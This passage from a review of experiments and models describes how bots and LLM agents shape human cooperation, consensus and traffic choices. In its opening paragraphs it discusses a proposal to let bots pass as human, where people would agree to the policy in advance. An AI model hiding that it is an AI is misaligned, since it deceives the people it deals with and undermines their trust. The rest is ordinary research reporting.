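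Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think that the people who deal with bots should decide whether some bots may pass as human. A bot cannot ask its partner for permission to do this without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where everyone accepts not knowing who is playing because it leads to better choices. They add that hiding a bot is harder to justify, because the screen also makes auditions fairer, while hidden bots may conflict with respect for the people they deal with.

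The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Human-Machine Interactions* gives the example of a help desk that might solve problems faster if callers took its bot for a person. The experiment did not test help desks, and callers usually want the same outcome as the people running the desk. The researchers also say that some conversations, such as giving negative feedback, may be easier with a known bot because nobody's feelings are at stake.

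Disclosure may affect more than cooperation during the game. On Reddit, people were less likely to reply to an account that said it was a bot, and in Harrell and Traeger's experiments, participants cooperated less with the next human after playing with a partner they believed was a bot. A full comparison of hidden and disclosed bots would have to include this later behaviour and how people respond when they find out that a bot has deceived them.

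## What changes as the share of AI agents grows

A few bots can help a group by behaving differently from the people around them. In the 2017 colour game, the noisy bots made random moves while people mostly took the best local option. Simulations suggest that the same rule does harm once most players follow it. LLM agents add another difficulty because many of them may run on the same model, so they may all respond to a situation in the same way. Two experiments from 2026 varied the number of LLM agents in a group, and several theoretical studies examine what share of bots is best for cooperation.

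### Copies of one model

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how similar language models' choices are when they choose separately. They gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a letter of the alphabet or a city. In one condition, any valid answer earned a reward. In another, players earned it only if they matched the answer of another player of their own kind, with whom they could not communicate. In the third, they earned it only if their answer differed from the other player's.

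When players were rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When players were rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Two players picking at random from 25 answers would match 4% of the time, and they would match 27% of the time if they picked from fewer than four.

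In their written reasoning, the models often correctly decided to choose something obscure, but two copies that reason alike can arrive at the same obscure answer. Telling a model to write a long list of answers and pick one at random reduced the problem. So did raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, though people still avoided each other's answers more reliably. Pairs of different models showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

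Similar behaviour should therefore help in the naming game, where players earn money by matching, and hurt in the colour game, where neighbours have to differ. Ballestero and colleagues did not mix people with models, so their experiment cannot show how people respond when many of the other players behave alike.

### Agreeing on how to describe a shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put LLM agents and people into a game that rewards matching. Each session had 24 players and 40 rounds. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, and each round had three steps:

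1. The software paired the players at random.
2. Both partners wrote one English sentence describing the figure, without seeing each other's.
3. Each partner then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Higher scores earned people more money.

The researchers recruited the human participants at universities in China. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images, and were instructed to earn as many points as possible. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were. The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between all pairs of sentences in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical.

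| Agents | People | Agreement | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Agreement was nearly as high with 18 agents as with three, but the descriptions were very different. With three agents, the group settled on comparing the figure to something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, it listed geometric parts, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a description compared the figure to a real thing, the average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. The people in the group with 18 agents were also less happy with the final description (*p* = 0.004).

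Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to two differences from people. The agents' descriptions were much more alike before any interaction, and their wording changed less over the game. A person in a group with eight agents meets one about every third round and reads much the same geometric description each time, while the human partners start out with many different ideas. The agents' wording is therefore the most common style early on, though no agent has instructions to promote it. The agents differ in this respect from the committed minority in the naming game, which had to make up about a quarter of the players to change a convention.

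With eight or 12 agents, a person has many partners of each kind. Writing "rabbit" tends to fit the humans and listing triangles tends to fit the agents, so neither style is clearly better. With 18 agents, more than three quarters of a person's partners are agents, so the geometric style works better.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the agents in groups that had eight agents. Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, and agreement did not change reliably. Agents told to keep their own wording had more influence, but agreement fell by another 9.6%. Replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model could not keep its wording stable from round to round, so the agents no longer pulled people in one direction.

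The paper reports that agents made up a third of the group but contributed 60.7% of the final shared vocabulary. Comparing these two figures overstates the agents' influence, because the vocabulary measure already adjusts for the numbers of agents and people. Equal influence per player would give 50%, not 33%. By that comparison, the agents had only modestly more influence on vocabulary than the people did.

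### One group at each share

Participant numbers show that Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition. Study records list 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people for the five shares of AI agents, exactly enough for one group of 24 at each share. The tests with altered instructions and the smaller model had 16 people each, so they were also single groups.

The study's main weakness is that each condition has a sample size of one. One all-human group might settle quickly on "rabbit" while another splits between "rabbit" and "dancer", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the agents from chance differences between groups. The reported *p*-values, many below 0.001, are calculated as if the members of a group were independent.

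The *p*-values may also be too low if the tests used adjusted agreement scores. Before comparing conditions, the researchers adjusted each player's score by removing that player's average over the whole session. The adjustments cancel out in the group average, so they do not affect the results in the table. But they make players within a group look more alike, which makes a difference between groups look more certain.

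The comparison of the two models suggests that a single group can establish little. At the same bot share, the group with the larger model and the group with the smaller model differed by 0.19, more than the all-human group differed from any of the four mixed groups in the table. Either the choice of model matters more than the share of agents, or groups vary a great deal by chance.

Part of the dip in the middle could also arise without anyone adapting badly. Agreement is an average over 276 pairs of players. Mixed pairs, made up of a person and an agent, account for 23% of these with three agents, 46% with eight, 52% with 12 and 39% with 18. If people and agents each agreed among themselves but ignored the other group, overall agreement would dip at the middle shares because mixed pairs are most common there. With 18 agents, 55% of the pairs consist of two agents and only 5% of two people,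 so the recovery is very weak evidence about whether the people agreed with each other.

There is some evidence that people adapted to the agents. In the groups with eight, 12 and 18 agents, people moved further towards the agents' opening descriptions than the agents moved towards people's. The evidence that agents adapted to people at the lowest share is much weaker, because it comes from three agents (*p* = 0.135). The higher agreement in that group is worth trying to repeat, but it gives no good reason to expect that one agent in eight will generally help people agree.

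Mixed groups can do better than groups of one kind. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that groups of people and LLM agents consistently outperformed both all-human and all-AI groups in a creative search task. The people kept exploring different ideas, but all-human groups were slow to make use of promising ones. The variety of ideas in the mixed groups fell between that of the all-human and all-AI groups. Two ways of searching could complement each other in that task, whereas any difference in style lowered the score in the description game.

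### Two roads and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a game in which players do best by spreading out. Every day, *N* commuters choose between two identical roads. If *n* of them take a road, each spends

20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes

on it. With 20 commuters split 10 and 10, everyone takes 60 minutes. With a split of 15 and 5, the busy road takes 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the quiet one takes 20 + 80 × 5/20 = 40. The average is (15 × 80 + 5 × 40)/20 = 70 minutes. A commuter who left the busy road would then take 44 minutes, a saving of 36.

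The researchers first ran the game with 50 agents, all using the model GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning. Each agent received its own road choices and travel times from the previous five days, along with an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. The only difference between conditions was a daily traffic message, and the researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Daily message | Typical travel time (minutes) |
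|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| The name of the less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the same road. Each agent apparently avoided the quiet road because it expected the others to move there. The road therefore stayed quiet, and the next day's message named it again. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though these may not be the real reasons for their choices.

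At a typical split of 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the busy road could have cut its travel time from 95 to 26 minutes by switching alone, so this was not a stuck state like those in the colour game. Even so, none of the ten groups escaped it in 100 rounds.

The trouble came from all the agents receiving the warning together. When only five agents in a group of 20 received it and the others saw yesterday's travel times, the typical travel time was 65 minutes, lower than the 71 minutes when everyone saw the times. Agents that saw the times chose the quieter road 69.5% of the time, while warned agents chose it only 3.8% of the time. If neither kind changes its habits when mixed, the average is an even split when the warned share is

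(69.5 − 50)/(69.5 − 3.8) ≈ 30%.

The two kinds of agent then make opposite mistakes, which roughly cancel out. This calculation predicts the best share fairly well but underestimates travel times near it, because it leaves out day-to-day variation.

People achieved a similar balance without such an arrangement. In 12 all-human groups of 20, average travel time was about 62 minutes, whether the groups saw the times or received the tip and warning. This is the average they would get if each person chose a road by flipping a coin. But some people nearly always took the tipped road and others nearly always avoided it, and these habits balanced out. The agents did not differ from one another to a comparable degree.

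### People beside the agents

Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 groups of 20 that mixed people and AI agents, with 240 people in all. Eight groups had five agents, eight had ten and eight had 15. Everyone received the tip and the warning. People knew that some players were AI-controlled, but not which ones or how many, and the agents' prompt did not mention people. The researchers measured imbalance as the average distance of a road's share from one half, so 0 is an even split and 0.5 means everyone is on the same road.

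| Agents in the group | Imbalance | Average time, people (minutes) | Average time, agents (minutes) | Average time, everyone (minutes) | How often people took the tipped road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 0.26 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |

The agents almost never took the tipped road, so in groups with 10 or 15 agents it was nearly always the quiet one. People could learn from experience to take it, and increasingly they did. In the groups with 15 agents, people chose it 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten. They did this without knowing the group's make-up. On average, they guessed that 63% of the group were agents when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

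People adapted, which kept the groups close to an even split until there were too many agents to offset. When ten agents take one road, ten people can restore the balance by taking the other. When 15 agents take one road, the best five people can do is the 15 and 5 split worked out above, which averages 70 minutes. The actual average was 71, so people had done nearly everything they could, and the remaining delay came from the agents' choices.

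In this game, the outcome changes sharply once agents make up more than half the group, because there are two equal roads. If one road had 10% of the capacity, or if there were three roads, the critical share would be different. Groups with 5 or 10 agents were no more unbalanced than the all-human groups, so almost all the increase in imbalance came between 10 and 15 agents.

The average time also combines people's gains with agents' losses. With 15 agents, people saved about 16 minutes compared with an even split, and agents lost about 20. If each agent had been driving for a client, three quarters of the clients would have had a slow journey. Nobody in the experiment lost time when the agents did, so it cannot show whether clients would notice and change their agents' instructions.

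### How far the two-road result carries

The experiment used the group as its unit. Imbalance was higher with 15 agents than with five in all eight sets of three groups, and the registered test gives *p* = 0.004 if the sets are independent. However, some sets shared a recruitment period. Counting those sets as one unit leaves too few units to reach the usual significance threshold, with *p*-values of 0.06 or 0.25 depending on how the sets are combined.

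The researchers did not assign people to the three kinds of group fully at random. They filled the groups that needed the most people first, so early arrivals more often played with few agents. They also approved some later sessions after seeing earlier results. These problems matter more for conclusions about people's behaviour than for the finding that groups with 15 agents were unbalanced, because 15 players on one road unbalance a group whoever the other five are. The researchers ran the all-human and all-agent groups separately, so comparisons with them are less secure than comparisons among the mixed groups.

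How the agents behave depends heavily on the model. In further all-agent runs, the warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash towards avoiding the quiet road. But it added only about 3 minutes to the average journey for Haiku and about 5 for Gemini, and neither model kept choosing only one road. Allowing GPT-5.4 mini to reason before answering reduced its average journey time under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75.

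But more reasoning does not always help. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road at its default reasoning setting even when the message contained no warning, with an average time of about 92 minutes. It may have produced the warning's argument on its own, since 88% of the reasons it gave in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

All the agents in the mixed groups used GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, so the results with people could be quite different with another model. The researchers also did not combine different models under the same message. If similarity is the cause, a group of agents that run on different models should spread out better, as long as those models lean in different directions. The three model families tested under the warning all leaned the same way, so mixing them would help less.

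### A best share of bots in theory

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, use a mathematical model to conclude that an intermediate share of bots is best for cooperation. The model is a social dilemma on a network where every player has *k* neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost *c* for each neighbour to receive a benefit *b*. From time to time, a simulated person copies the choice of a human neighbour and is slightly more likely to copy one who earned more. The bots never change their choices, and people do not copy them.

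The researchers compare two kinds of bot. A neutral bot gives nothing and takes nothing, so it is in effect an empty place. A tit-for-tat-like bot rewards a cooperating neighbour with the gain from mutual cooperation, *b* − *c*, and gives a defector nothing. Fu and colleagues say that bots favour cooperation if more than half of the people cooperate on average in the long run. This happens when the bot share exceeds

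((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1)/(*k* − 1) for tit-for-tat-like bots, and

((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1)/((*c*/*b*)(*k* − 1)) for neutral bots.

Suppose cooperating costs 2 and gives the neighbour 7, so *c*/*b* is about 0.286, and everyone has four neighbours. The top of both fractions is 0.286 × 4 − 1, or about 0.143. Dividing this by 3 gives a threshold of 4.8% for tit-for-tat-like bots, and dividing it by 0.286 × 3 gives 16.7% for neutral bots.

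Neutral bots, which do nothing, can help cooperation by lowering the number of human neighbours each person has. On fixed networks, as explained earlier, cooperation needs *b*/*c* to be larger than the number of neighbours. Here *b*/*c* is 3.5 and everyone has four neighbours, so cooperation fails without bots. If one of a person's neighbours is known to be human and each of the other three is human with probability 1 − *p*, the person has 1 + 3(1 − *p*) human neighbours on average. This average is 3.5 at a bot share of 16.7%, and above that share the condition for cooperation is met.

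The table applies the researchers' formula to the same example, using their simulation settings of 800 positions and people who respond very weakly to earnings. The figures are approximate, and the formula is less accurate when bots are in the majority.

| Bot share | People who cooperate, tit-for-tat-like bots | People who cooperate, neutral bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 15% | 64% | 49% |
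| 40% | 78% | 55% |
| 80% | 61% | 53% |

Adding bots at first shields cooperators from defectors, and tit-for-tat-like bots also make cooperation profitable. But cooperation in this model spreads only when one person copies another. As bots fill the network, people have fewer human neighbours to copy, so clusters of cooperators cannot grow. Eventually earnings hardly affect what people do, and random changes return the group to about 50% cooperation rather than to general defection. This decline might not occur if people could learn directly from how bots treat them.

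The model assumes weak selection, meaning that earnings barely influence whom people copy. In the simulations, a neighbour who earned one unit more was only 0.2% more likely to be copied. This assumption makes the equations solvable, but people in paid experiments often respond much more strongly to money, so the thresholds may not hold for them. The model also places bots at random, which leaves out any benefit from central positions. Because its ties are fixed, it cannot represent the single bot that raised cooperation in 2020 by suggesting ties.

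The 2020 study allows a rough check. In one of its conditions, each person's neighbours were one tit-for-tat bot and an average of 4.4 people, and *c*/*b* was 0.5. With 5.4 neighbours, the formula gives a threshold of 39%, but bots made up only about 19% of the average person's neighbours. The model therefore predicts that these bots would fail, and cooperation did decline. The check is rough because the human network kept changing and the game lasted only 30 rounds, whereas the formula describes the long run.

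People may also earn less even when the cooperation rate rises, because they have fewer human neighbours to cooperate with. In the example above, each act of cooperation creates a gain of 5, so the average person earns 5 times the number of human neighbours times the cooperation rate. Without bots, this is 5 × 4 × 0.42 = 8.4. With 40% neutral bots, the average person has 2.4 human neighbours and earns 5 × 2.4 × 0.55 = 6.6.

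He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, found the same conflict in simulations of bots that raise or lower their neighbours' earnings by a fixed amount, whatever the neighbours do. An intermediate share of bots could again be best for cooperation, and fewer bots were needed to promote it when they lowered earnings than when they raised them. But where cooperation survived, total earnings generally fell as bots took places that people could have filled.

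### The same bots in different games

Whether a growing share of bots helps also depends on the game. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, modelled the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game in large populations where anyone can meet anyone. Their bots cooperate with a fixed probability, whatever their partners do, while simulated people shift towards whichever choice earns more. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other dug, but would dig alone rather than stay stuck, so cooperating earns more than not cooperating when few others do it.

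The table uses the example payoffs from the paper and gives the bot shares at which people all end up making the same choice.

| Game | When cooperating pays | Bots that always cooperate | Bots that always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Never | Everyone still defects | Everyone still defects |
| Stag hunt | More than 33% of others cooperate | Above 33%, all people cooperate | Above 67%, all people defect |
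| Snowdrift | Fewer than 71% of others cooperate | Above 71%, all people defect | Above 29%, all people cooperate |

The thresholds follow from the second column. In the stag hunt, once a third of the population consists of cooperating bots, cooperating is the better choice even if every person is defecting. In the snowdrift game, people do the opposite of what the bots do. Guo and colleagues stress the surprising result that defecting bots make people cooperate, but this extra cooperation only offsets the bots' defection. Without bots, 71% of the population cooperates, and the figure is the same when 29% are defecting bots and everyone else cooperates.

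Real people made the same kind of adjustment in the two-road experiment, where they took the road that the agents avoided and gained from doing so. In the snowdrift game, however, enough defecting bots leave people doing all the work and earning less than they would among themselves.

Unlike Guo and colleagues, Fu and colleagues found that bots support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results differ partly because of the network. As the number of neighbours grows, Fu and colleagues' threshold for neutral bots approaches 100%, so these bots are useless in a large group where everyone meets everyone. Their tit-for-tat-like bots still help there because they reward only cooperators, while Guo and colleagues' bots treat everybody alike. When Guo and colleagues simulated networks with limited ties and let people copy bots as well as each other, cooperative bots raised cooperation in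 the Prisoner's Dilemma too.

Bots' position in a network could matter far more than their number. In one set of simulations, Guo and colleagues placed ten bots in a network of about 10,000 players, a bot share of 0.1%. A few positions in the network were very highly connected. The bots hardly changed how much the other players cooperated when placed at random, but they had a clear effect when placed in the most connected positions, especially in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt.
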